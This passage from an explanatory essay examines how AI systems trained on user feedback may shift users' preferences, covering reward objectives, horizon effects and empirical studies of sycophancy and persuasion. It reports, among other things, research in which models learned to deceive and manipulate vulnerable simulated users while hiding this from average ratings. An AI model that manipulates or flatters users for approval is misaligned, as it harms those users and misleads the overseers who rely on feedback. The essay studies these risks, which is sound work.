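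| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen θ* | Depends on which Bob the developer chooses | Someone has to decide which evaluation is correct |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Five of the eight leave Bob alone, but that is partly because the example starts with the version of him that most readers trust.

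If the system meets Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective instead recommends showing him the content. Judged by his views at that point, showing it three times scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If he later drifted back to his original views, the best policy would be to convert him again, because his new objection would not count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward model from time to time would not necessarily prevent this, because if the system keeps Bob converted, he will tell the developer at each update that he wants more of the same content.

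A version of the computer game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot share a kitchen, shows how a system could lock in or change a person's preferences without communicating with her. Each finished dish is worth 25 points and requires three onions and one plate. The player also gets bonus points from tasks she enjoys, and doing a task makes her enjoy it more. If she cares only about plates, a dish earns her one bonus point, but if she cares only about onions, it earns her three. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block a plate-loving player's way to the plates until she gives up and carries onions, which she then starts to like. Her new taste for onions is an adaptive preference. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to keep the same player away from the onions, even when carrying one across the kitchen would help the team.

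Initial reward can favor changing a person, even though training gives no credit for the new evaluation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his assistant could motivate him to. Becoming a poet would change his preferences, and he would dislike the life. By his initial evaluation, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, although from then on he would score his life at −10 per step.

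Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the evaluations the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing. Suppose the system meets converted Bob, who would return to his original views if the system did nothing for one step. Converted Bob then judges the first step and original Bob judges the other two. The best plan is to show the content once and stop, for a score of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This improves on lock-in only if the system sticks to its plan. If it makes a new plan at each step, starting from Bob's current views, it meets converted Bob every time, shows him the content again and never stops.

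Natural-shifts reward also judges a system by the preferences a person would have developed anyway. If an assistant taught a user to respect neighbours he would otherwise have gone on despising, the reward would score that lesson by the preferences he would have had without it. The constrained version of real-time reward goes further and forbids any departure from the baseline, so a system following it could not teach him respect at all.

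### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the table permits some influence. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π as judged throughout by a person in cognitive state θ. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

A policy is permitted if no version of the person that the system could bring about would have preferred the system to do nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a second condition requires the policy to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other permitted policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The objective, ParetoUD, combines the two conditions.

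The requirement resembles a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Under that test, a person should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. Bob's conversion would pass a test that required agreement only afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which ParetoUD does recommend influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can convince them to do either. A future Taylor would prefer whichever career they had taken up, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to push Taylor into either career. This protects Taylor from ending up worse off than without the system, but it lets the system or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, rather than Taylor, determine which career they pursue.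 A good careers adviser would probably help Taylor find out which one they wanted.

The veto can also have odd effects, because it belongs to every self the system *could* produce. Suppose an assistant is helping a man learn to read, which he welcomes. If an upgrade enables the assistant to turn him into someone who despises reading, that possible man also gets a veto, and the lessons may be blocked even though the assistant never uses its new ability. A system with more ways of corrupting people would therefore have less permission to help them. That might be sensible caution with a dangerous system, but it gives the objections of a self whom only manipulation could create as much weight as those of the actual learner.

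### Longer and shorter horizons

Another approach is to keep a simple objective and limit how many steps ahead the system plans. Bob's case shows why that might work. Showing him the content at each of H steps yields 100H − 200 in real-time reward, while doing nothing yields 10H, so conversion yields more once H reaches 3. If original Bob objected a hundred times more strongly and scored his first exposure at −10,000, conversion would yield more only once H reached 113. A long enough horizon would outweigh his objection however strong it was.

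Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers finite problems with two cognitive states, in which actions have certain effects, the person moves from the first state to the second only if the system takes a particular influence action, and she can never move back. (Bob can return to his original views, so his case illustrates the reasoning without meeting that condition.) Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited horizon. Suppose that for some positive number ε,

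$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon$$

where the first term is the average that some policy achieves after changing the person, and the second is the best average of any policy that never changes her. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

The proof works because changing her takes a limited number of steps, so the reward lost in doing so is also limited. The total advantage grows by more than ε with each step added, so over a long enough horizon it outweighs that loss. The changed person need only be slightly easier to please, on average. The theorem does not establish that people can be changed in this way, or that training would find the method.

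Shortening the horizon removes some influence incentives. A system that never looks more than five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes six, and it isn't rewarded for accepting a loss now in exchange for a gain beyond its horizon. But some influence increases reward immediately. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news, and the reader then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, while a reader who has just been misled scores anything at 1. A system that looks one step ahead serves the clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 9, but news twice earns 10.

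With two steps, the best plan is news followed by clickbait, which earns 13. The system protects the reader's trust only while that trust can still increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version, where under real-time reward the system serves news until the last step and then switches to clickbait. A system that always plans two steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it keeps serving news.

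Initial reward and natural-shifts reward, two of the objectives meant to prevent influence, do worse here. Under both, the system recommends clickbait at every step. Initial reward scores recommendations by the reader's preferences at the start, when she trusted the site, and natural-shifts reward uses the preferences she would have had under the news-only baseline, where she would still trust it, so her actual disappointment doesn't affect either score.

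YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues. But a longer horizon might also allow a recommender to discover that it can increase its reward by making people addicted, which takes time. A change that removes the incentive for one kind of influence can thus create an incentive for another. The incentive for a single kind can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed examples, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each step after that. Influence has the higher total reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction has the higher total for all others. A developer who tested the system at 5 steps and at 16 would find no incentive for influence at either.

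It can also be hard to know how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender predicted how long a user's session would last after each possible recommendation and chose the video with the highest prediction. Although it chose one video at a time, its predictions covered the rest of the session. Suppose the company then repeatedly retrains the predictor on sessions the recommender has shaped and uses the new predictions to choose videos. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions become accurate enough, this leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real recommenders may never reach that policy, because predictions contain errors, tastes change for other reasons, and sites filter the results. Still, a developer can't rule out long-term influence just because the system chooses one item at a time.

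### Removing the reward for influence

Instead of shortening the horizon, a developer could try to avoid rewarding the system for its effect on the person, for example by restricting how it learns what she wants.

Suppose a meal-planning assistant assigns equal probability to a new customer preferring mild or spicy food. It is better at planning mild meals, so it expects 10 points if it learns that he likes mild food and 6 if it learns that he likes spicy food. If it asks a neutral question, its expected score is 8. A leading question about how spicy food upsets people's sleep would raise the chance of the answer "mild" to 0.9 and the expected score to 9.6. A learning process like this is *riggable*, because the system's actions can push it, on average, towards a reward function that suits the system.

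A process is *unriggable* if no action changes its expected result. If the assistant tossed a coin instead of asking, the chance of "mild" would stay at one half, so the process would not be rigged, but the result would have nothing to do with the customer. The stronger property of being *uninfluenceable* rules this out by requiring that the reward function depend only on facts outside the system's control. The assistant can still ask questions, but the answers are only evidence about facts that are already settled.

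For a fixed preference, this is what a developer would want. But if preferences can change, the leading question may make the customer prefer mild food, and a report that he does will then be accurate. To make the process uninfluenceable, the developer has to specify a preference that the assistant can't affect, such as the one the customer had when they met. This keeps the system from changing the target of training, but it doesn't protect the person, because it brings back initial reward, along with lock-in and the possibility of pushing people like Derek into lives they will dislike.

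Farquhar, Carey and Everitt took a different approach in 2022 with *path-specific objectives*. A recommendation can lead to clicks along two causal paths. The user may click because she likes the video, and the video may also change her tastes, leading to more clicks later. A path-specific objective gives credit only for effects along permitted paths. To block the path through the user's tastes, the developer scores later clicks as if her tastes had developed without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore group this work with natural-shifts reward. In Bob's case, his second and third exposures would score −100 each instead of 100, so converting him would no longer increase the system's total reward.

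Blocking the path removes the *reward* for changing Bob's mind, but the content may still change it. If the system shows him a video for some other reason and it converts him, the objective doesn't penalize the change. The approach depends on the hope that accidental effects are usually milder than effects the system gains from. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the condition that justifies this hope "stability". According to Carroll and colleagues, their simulated recommender shows that this condition can fail, and many real settings do not seem stable in this sense. Clickbait suggests why, since a headline written only to win a click can damage a reader's trust even if the system gains nothing from the damage.

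A developer can address side effects directly by penalising shifts in preferences, as Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed for recommender systems in 2022. The developer first trains a model to predict how users' preferences will change, then chooses a policy that seems safe, and penalises recommendations that would move preferences away from where the safe policy would have taken them. In the notation used above, the objective has roughly the form

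$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t) - \lambda\, D\big(P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi),\, P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\big)$$

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are and λ sets the size of the penalty. A very large λ gives almost the same result as forbidding influence.

Suppose the system receives a penalty for every step Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, he is converted for two, so a penalty of more than 35 per step makes inaction better. A penalty of 90 is enough at any horizon, because a converted step then yields no more reward than an ordinary one and the system never recovers the initial loss. A developer would rarely know these numbers. The penalty also requires data on how preferences change and a safe policy to compare with. It measures how far preferences move regardless of the reason, so a cook would receive the same penalty for winning someone over to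 an unfamiliar dish as for talking him out of his favourite.

A person could instead inspect the predicted shift in preferences. A reviewer who saw that a feed was likely to make users contemptuous of their neighbours could reject it without watching it, and so without being exposed to its influence. But the reviewer would be using their own view of which changes are good.

### The same numbers with a different story

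Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's example with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't like it.

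Diana's case and Bob's have the same mathematical structure, with the same number of states and actions, the same scores and the same transitions. Maximising real-time reward means converting Bob and nudging Diana, while maximising initial reward means leaving both of them alone. Many people would want to protect Bob from the conspiracy content but let the trainer nudge Diana, because her energised self seems a better guide to what she wants from her life. If they are right, no objective that uses only this mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases. The penalty of 90 per step that protects Bob would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

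Carroll and colleagues mark their verdict on nudging Diana as uncertain, since she may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered, and overriding them could be paternalistic. But the argument only requires that the right verdicts on the trainer's nudges and the conspiracy videos could differ, and they clearly could if the nudges were honest reminders and the videos were lies.

If it matters that the videos were lies, the developer should include that in the description, and there is no mathematical obstacle to doing so. Carroll and colleagues show that once someone has chosen an objective, however complicated, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process by including the entire history in the state. A developer could in principle distinguish the Alice who was persuaded from the Alice whose assistant kept changing the subject. But to write such an objective, the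 developer must already have decided which features of a history make a change acceptable, and the mathematics doesn't provide a way to decide that.

To measure autonomy, a developer must again choose between asking users before a change and asking them after it. Suppose the system earns extra reward whenever users approve of how they have changed. If it asks them afterwards, converted Bob will approve, so the system gains by producing people who approve. This repeats the problem with final reward, except that users are approving the change rather than the content. If it asks beforehand, tired Diana will refuse, which is the drawback of initial reward. Requiring approval both times protects Bob, but a single moment of dissent would block both Diana's change and Alice's original plan to eat better. The developer could limit the question to how the change came about, as in Ammann's test of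 whether a person can direct and stop it. The system would still gain by making people *feel* that they could stop it.

The theorem on long horizons gives a further reason not to count autonomy as just another term in the total score. Suppose the developer subtracts 1,000 points once if the system violates Bob's autonomy. Converting Bob then yields a higher total from the fourteenth step on. A larger penalty only delays that point, since Bob, once converted, keeps adding 100 points at every step. A constraint that no amount of satisfaction can outweigh avoids this problem. But the only constraint on influence in the table, which forbids any departure from the inaction baseline, would stop a teacher as well as a propagandist. A more selective constraint would have to name particular kinds of influence, such as lying to the user or ignoring her request to stop, and the developer would have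 to defend that list on grounds other than the scores.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a correct objective exists, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs without one. They point out that people often help each other acceptably with no general theory of how to treat someone who is changing. A friend who wanted to get Diana off the couch would probably know things that the four numbers she shares with Bob leave out, such as whether she was ill, whether she had asked for encouragement last week, and how she had taken it the last time.

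## What have studies found about AI influence on users' preferences and ratings?

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob's and Diana's scores to show what different objectives would reward. Researchers have mostly studied indirectly whether real assistants change what their users want. They have measured what people believe after talking to an AI system, how they rate it, what they do next, what they say they want, and whether they later regret anything. There is much more evidence about ratings and beliefs than about preferences.

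### Ratings of real conversations

The largest set of observations comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, her value judgements or her actions. A conversation could distort value judgements if the user handed moral questions over to Claude. They rated the risk as moderate if she regularly asked questions such as whether she was a good person, and as severe if she said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

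Severe cases of this kind made up between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. Severe cases involving beliefs, such as Claude agreeing that there was a government plot, made up 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases of all three kinds made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures count opportunities for distortion, whether or not any occurred. For example, a woman who asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding may get the answer she would have reached alone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user writing that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements.

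That null result is weak evidence that Claude did not change people's values. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, their method detects distortion only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may have nothing to complain about. Once soothed, Alice would never write that she regretted losing her worries. The study would probably not even count her as a possible case, because she never asked for a moral verdict and the pattern was visible only across months of conversations.

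Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having made value judgements or taken actions that were not their own. (Unlike the random sample, this one contained some distorted value judgements.) The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since regret was one of the signs, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

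The high ratings have several possible explanations. Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts they got, so they may have been pleased to get an answer. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked for their own view instead. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and satisfied users may be more likely to do so. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. But the people giving ratings may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that individual users became more deferential.

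### Flattery in controlled experiments

Several experiments have tested how people respond to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version they published in *Science* under the same title (2026) has three, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

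In the most realistic of these, 800 people each recalled a conflict with someone in their own life and discussed it with a language model for eight turns. The model either endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial assistants do, or disapproved of it. People who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back.

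The other two experiments used written scenarios based on posts to an online forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The sycophantic reply raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, perhaps because they had no memories of the events that might contradict it. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less and thought it worse when they believed it came from AI, but it affected their judgement about as much. These labels did not warn participants that the reply was one-sided.

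Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although participants didn't have to send what they wrote.

A developer who collected only the quality ratings would conclude that the sycophantic replies were better. But the replies had just influenced the raters' judgement, so their ratings can't show whether they were right to feel more justified. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

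The main weakness of these experiments is that every reply took a side. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, partly because people often read a supposedly neutral reply as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral assistant by using a second model call to remove validating language from its answers. People who talked to their sycophantic assistant were more certain of their views than those who talked to one that challenged them, but not detectably more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them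 worse at seeing that person's side, than a neutral conversation did. The two studies asked different questions, so their results are compatible, but the comparisons with a neutral assistant suggest that flattery may change people's judgement less than the comparison with criticism implies.

People may also like flattery without having acquired the taste from an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, for three turns each, and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Three turns is hardly long enough to form a new taste, so high ratings for agreeable answers are poor evidence that an assistant has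 changed what its users want.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI used ratings both to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and to decide whether to launch it. OpenAI says that in the trial before the launch, it looked at users' clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the new version. The trial results and the company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

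The trial was not an independent check on the training, because a model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether it gets them through better answers or flattery. The expert testers were more likely to notice the difference because they were asking a different question.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and changed the model's instructions that Sunday night because of what it had seen over the weekend. User feedback was among the signals it monitored, so feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI published no figures, and it is unclear whether average ratings fell or people complained in other ways.

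Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a model for influencing users' preferences. OpenAI reported no measurements of what users wanted before and after the update, and most users had the update for only a few days.

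### Training on users' approval

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but Williams and Carroll (2024) studied a smaller version of it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning on the reactions of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

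Such selective behaviour is difficult to spot. If a developer read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them belonged to the vulnerable 2%. The average rating wouldn't reveal it either, because the manipulated users would give high ratings.

The simulation determined which users were vulnerable and how they reacted. The experiments therefore show that training can find and exploit a weakness if the feedback contains one, but they do not show how many real people have such weaknesses or whether exploiting them would change what those people want.

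More recent evidence from Anthropic's own models is less alarming. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the company's term for a reward model, that it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that tended to elicit replies with potential for distortion, such as a verdict on a question of values. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of potentially distorting replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had scored such replies higher.

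Anthropic's preference model therefore doesn't seem to have the same leaning as users' raw ratings, although it doesn't correct for it either. The test may understate the danger, because choosing among answers that Claude already gives is a much weaker process than reinforcement learning, which can teach a model new tactics. Influence can also arise when developers reward something that sounds harmless. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who also worked on the study of neutral and sycophantic assistants, reported in Nature in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

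### Do the effects last?

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises some earlier experiments on persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it was talking to. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

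The conspiracy result shows that AI can cause lasting changes in belief, but such changes aren't necessarily bad. If people gave up a theory because of good evidence against it, they resemble the persuaded Alice. People who used the writing assistants may be closer to the soothed Alice, since they went for help with a text, not for arguments about policy. All three experiments concern opinions or beliefs, and people can change those without wanting anything different for themselves.

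Two longer trials come closer to measuring preferences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, which ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned people to versions at random. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and completed a survey a month later.

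At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the others more so. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

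Attachment, unlike enjoyment, grew over the month. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points out of 100 higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It increased in every group, but faster with those versions. So people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time while becoming more reluctant to part with them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can go on wanting something they like less and less. A company that tracked only how often people came back might therefore miss the decline in enjoyment.

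Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at something ending. Letting the model use participants' earlier conversations made no difference to how appealing they found it, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Relationship-seeking versions did increase people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. That is close to a change in preference, though intentions reported during a trial may not last long after it.

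Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal problems, most of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Every week they reported how inclined they were to turn to the assistant for advice, and how inclined to turn to friends and family. The sycophantic group still preferred to turn to people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group.

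This is one of the best measurements so far of an AI system affecting what people want, but the change may partly have been one of belief. Participants had learned that this particular assistant was pleasant to confide in, and someone who has always wanted an understanding listener might reasonably turn to it more often. The difference also appeared early and stayed about the same size, so it did not build up with use. And the researchers had no exact starting point for it. Before the trial they had asked about AI chatbots in general, and afterwards they asked about the assigned one. (Taking the earlier answers into account did not change the conclusion.)

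People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). But they spent as much time with other people and felt as well understood by them. The study also detected no effect on their intellectual humility or on how they compared themselves with the average person. A company's logs would not record most of these outcomes.

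Participants in the British trial felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, while those who talked to the sycophantic or neutral assistant in the American trial felt more understood. The trials used different models, questions and topics, and about half of the British participants were discussing politics. Until someone explains why the results differ, a developer shouldn't assume that feelings of closeness grow or fade with use.

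### A model of a whole population

Trials of a few weeks can't show what happens when most people have used an assistant for years. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind explore this with mathematical modelling and simulations, without data from human participants. In their model, each person has an assistant that learns her values from her past behaviour and pulls her back towards those values. Meanwhile, the world changes, and so do the values that would suit her circumstances.

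Write V for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would suit her circumstances. In the version with one person, they change as follows:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. From the second equation, the assistant's model trails the person by v/λ. Substituting this into the first equation gives the person's distance behind E:

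$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With the default values from Tomašev and colleagues' simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person trails by 40v, compared with 20v without the assistant's pull. The assistant doubles the delay even though it never pushes her towards anything new. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the delay would be 24v.

None of the trials looked for this kind of influence. If influence is measured against the inaction baseline, an assistant can influence people by keeping their preferences as they are, so a developer can't take stable feedback as a sign that the assistant has had no effect. But this result follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past selves. An assistant trained to win approval might pull them somewhere else, as Alice's did. The size of α for real assistants is unknown, and so is whether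 a single number can describe it.

### From these measurements to autonomy

None of these measurements is a measurement of autonomy. Each leaves out something that the philosophical accounts require.

| What researchers measured | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | More thumbs-up for conversations that might distort users' judgement (Sharma and colleagues) | Why users liked them, and how they would have rated a different reply |
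| Beliefs | People became surer that they were in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether they would have accepted the influence if they had known about it |
| Behaviour | Fewer apologies in messages about a conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether they wanted something different or only believed something different |
| Preferences | A weaker preference for friends and family over AI as advisers (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Whether it lasts, and whether it survives learning its cause |
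| Later regret | Users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted (Sharma and colleagues) | What happened to people whose standards changed too, and who regret nothing |

Combining the existing results would not fill these gaps, because the results come from different people using different systems. Christman's test, for instance, depends on how someone would have reacted before the influence had finished working, so researchers have to plan for the test before she starts using the system.

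### A study that would narrow the gap

To test whether an assistant can give people a taste for warm comments on their writing, researchers could start by recording what participants want before they use it. Each participant would choose between warm and blunt comments on several drafts and explain why, then choose again for a draft she was about to submit for a prize. The prize would help separate what she wants from what she finds pleasant when little depends on it.

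Each participant would also read descriptions of ways her taste might change. For example, she might find out that blunt comments are often mistaken, or get so used to praise that criticism begins to hurt. She would mark the changes she would accept for herself. Her answers would preserve the kind of judgement that the soothed Alice could no longer give by the fifth month.

The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of four groups for three months. One group would use an assistant that praises their work and plays down its faults. Another would use an assistant that openly argues for warm comments, with evidence participants can check. A third would use a neutral assistant, and a fourth would use none. The first two groups correspond to the soothed and the persuaded Alice. The fourth would provide an estimate of the inaction baseline.

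In a hypothetical study, every group chooses warm comments 27% of the time at the start. Three months later, the figure is 73% in the group that received praise and 40% in the group without an assistant. The praise group's figure rose by 46 points, but 13 of those would probably have happened anyway, so the assistant's effect is 33 points. The comments should all come from a source that nobody in the study has used, so that the researchers don't measure loyalty to a product.

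Halfway through, the researchers would give a random half of each assistant group an accurate account of how the assistant had been responding to them, with examples from their own conversations. The rest would get the same account at the end of the three months. If people stop preferring warm comments when they learn where the preference came from, it probably had the kind of covert explanation that Colburn describes. If they keep the preference, the result is harder to interpret, because the assistant may also have influenced the standards they use to judge it. It would help to compare the people told halfway through with those told at the end, and to check the list each person made at the beginning of the changes they would find acceptable.

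Finally, everyone would go without the assistant for three months and then make the original choices again. If the praise group and the group with no assistant now chose alike, the assistant would have affected people's ratings temporarily without giving them a lasting preference. If a difference remained, the researchers could ask participants whether they were glad of the change and compare their answers with what they had earlier said they would accept. They should also test whether participants could still judge a draft unaided and whether they trusted their own judgement, since Benson would want to know both about Ruth.

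Such a study would be large but feasible. The effects on preferences and social satisfaction in the American trial were about 0.2 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual significance level requires about 390 people per group. Splitting each of the three assistant groups in two by when people heard the explanation, and adding the group without an assistant, makes seven groups, so about 2,750 people would have to finish. In the British trial, 89% of the 2,028 participants finished four weeks of almost daily conversations, though more would probably drop out over six months.

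Participants would have to agree to be influenced in a way that the researchers would explain only later, and people who agree to that may be unusual. It would also be difficult to find participants whose preferences no assistant had already influenced. Of the British adults Kirk and colleagues recruited, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, so for many people the first measurement would come after that influence had begun.

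## Can reflection, disclosure and the freedom to change course protect people?

A six-month study would come too late for people who already use an assistant every day. Developers can also change how an assistant talks to users, or how they collect feedback, to give users a better chance of noticing an influence and deciding what to do about it. Procedural accounts of autonomy suggest that developers should help people reflect before training a model on their judgements, and researchers have already developed a working method for this.

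### Helping people work out what they value

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews a person about her values and then uses the interview as her personal reward model. They start from the psychological finding that people often have no existing preferences about unfamiliar matters and construct them when asked. The interview helps meet Frankfurt's and Christman's conditions because it prompts her to consider which of her reasons she wants to count.

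In the first of two studies, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a blue character pick apples and collect rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, one for each of the four characters. The interview went as follows:

1. The system sorted possible scenes into groups and showed the participant a typical scene from each.
2. She said whether the blue character was being respectful, and why.
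3. A language model guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider.
4. She explained why those features did or didn't matter to her. If her view had changed, she went through the scenes again.
5. The system picked the new scene it was least sure how to label and asked her about it.
6. A language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge further scenes on her behalf.

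Blair and colleagues compared this with a similar system that collected examples and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. The reflective version had a balanced accuracy of 68% and the other 59%, where guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the reflective version was right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the other. With so few people, the confidence interval for that gain is wide, from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own labels did better on the dilemmas, at 79%, so the interview is most useful when people disagree and examples are scarce.

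The interview also led seven of the 21 participants to revise their views enough to go through the scenes again, and several told the researchers that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. Blair and colleagues write that the suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect, and count this in favour of reflective dialogue. The change may well be an improvement, since someone who had never thought about the rubbish now has a more considered view.

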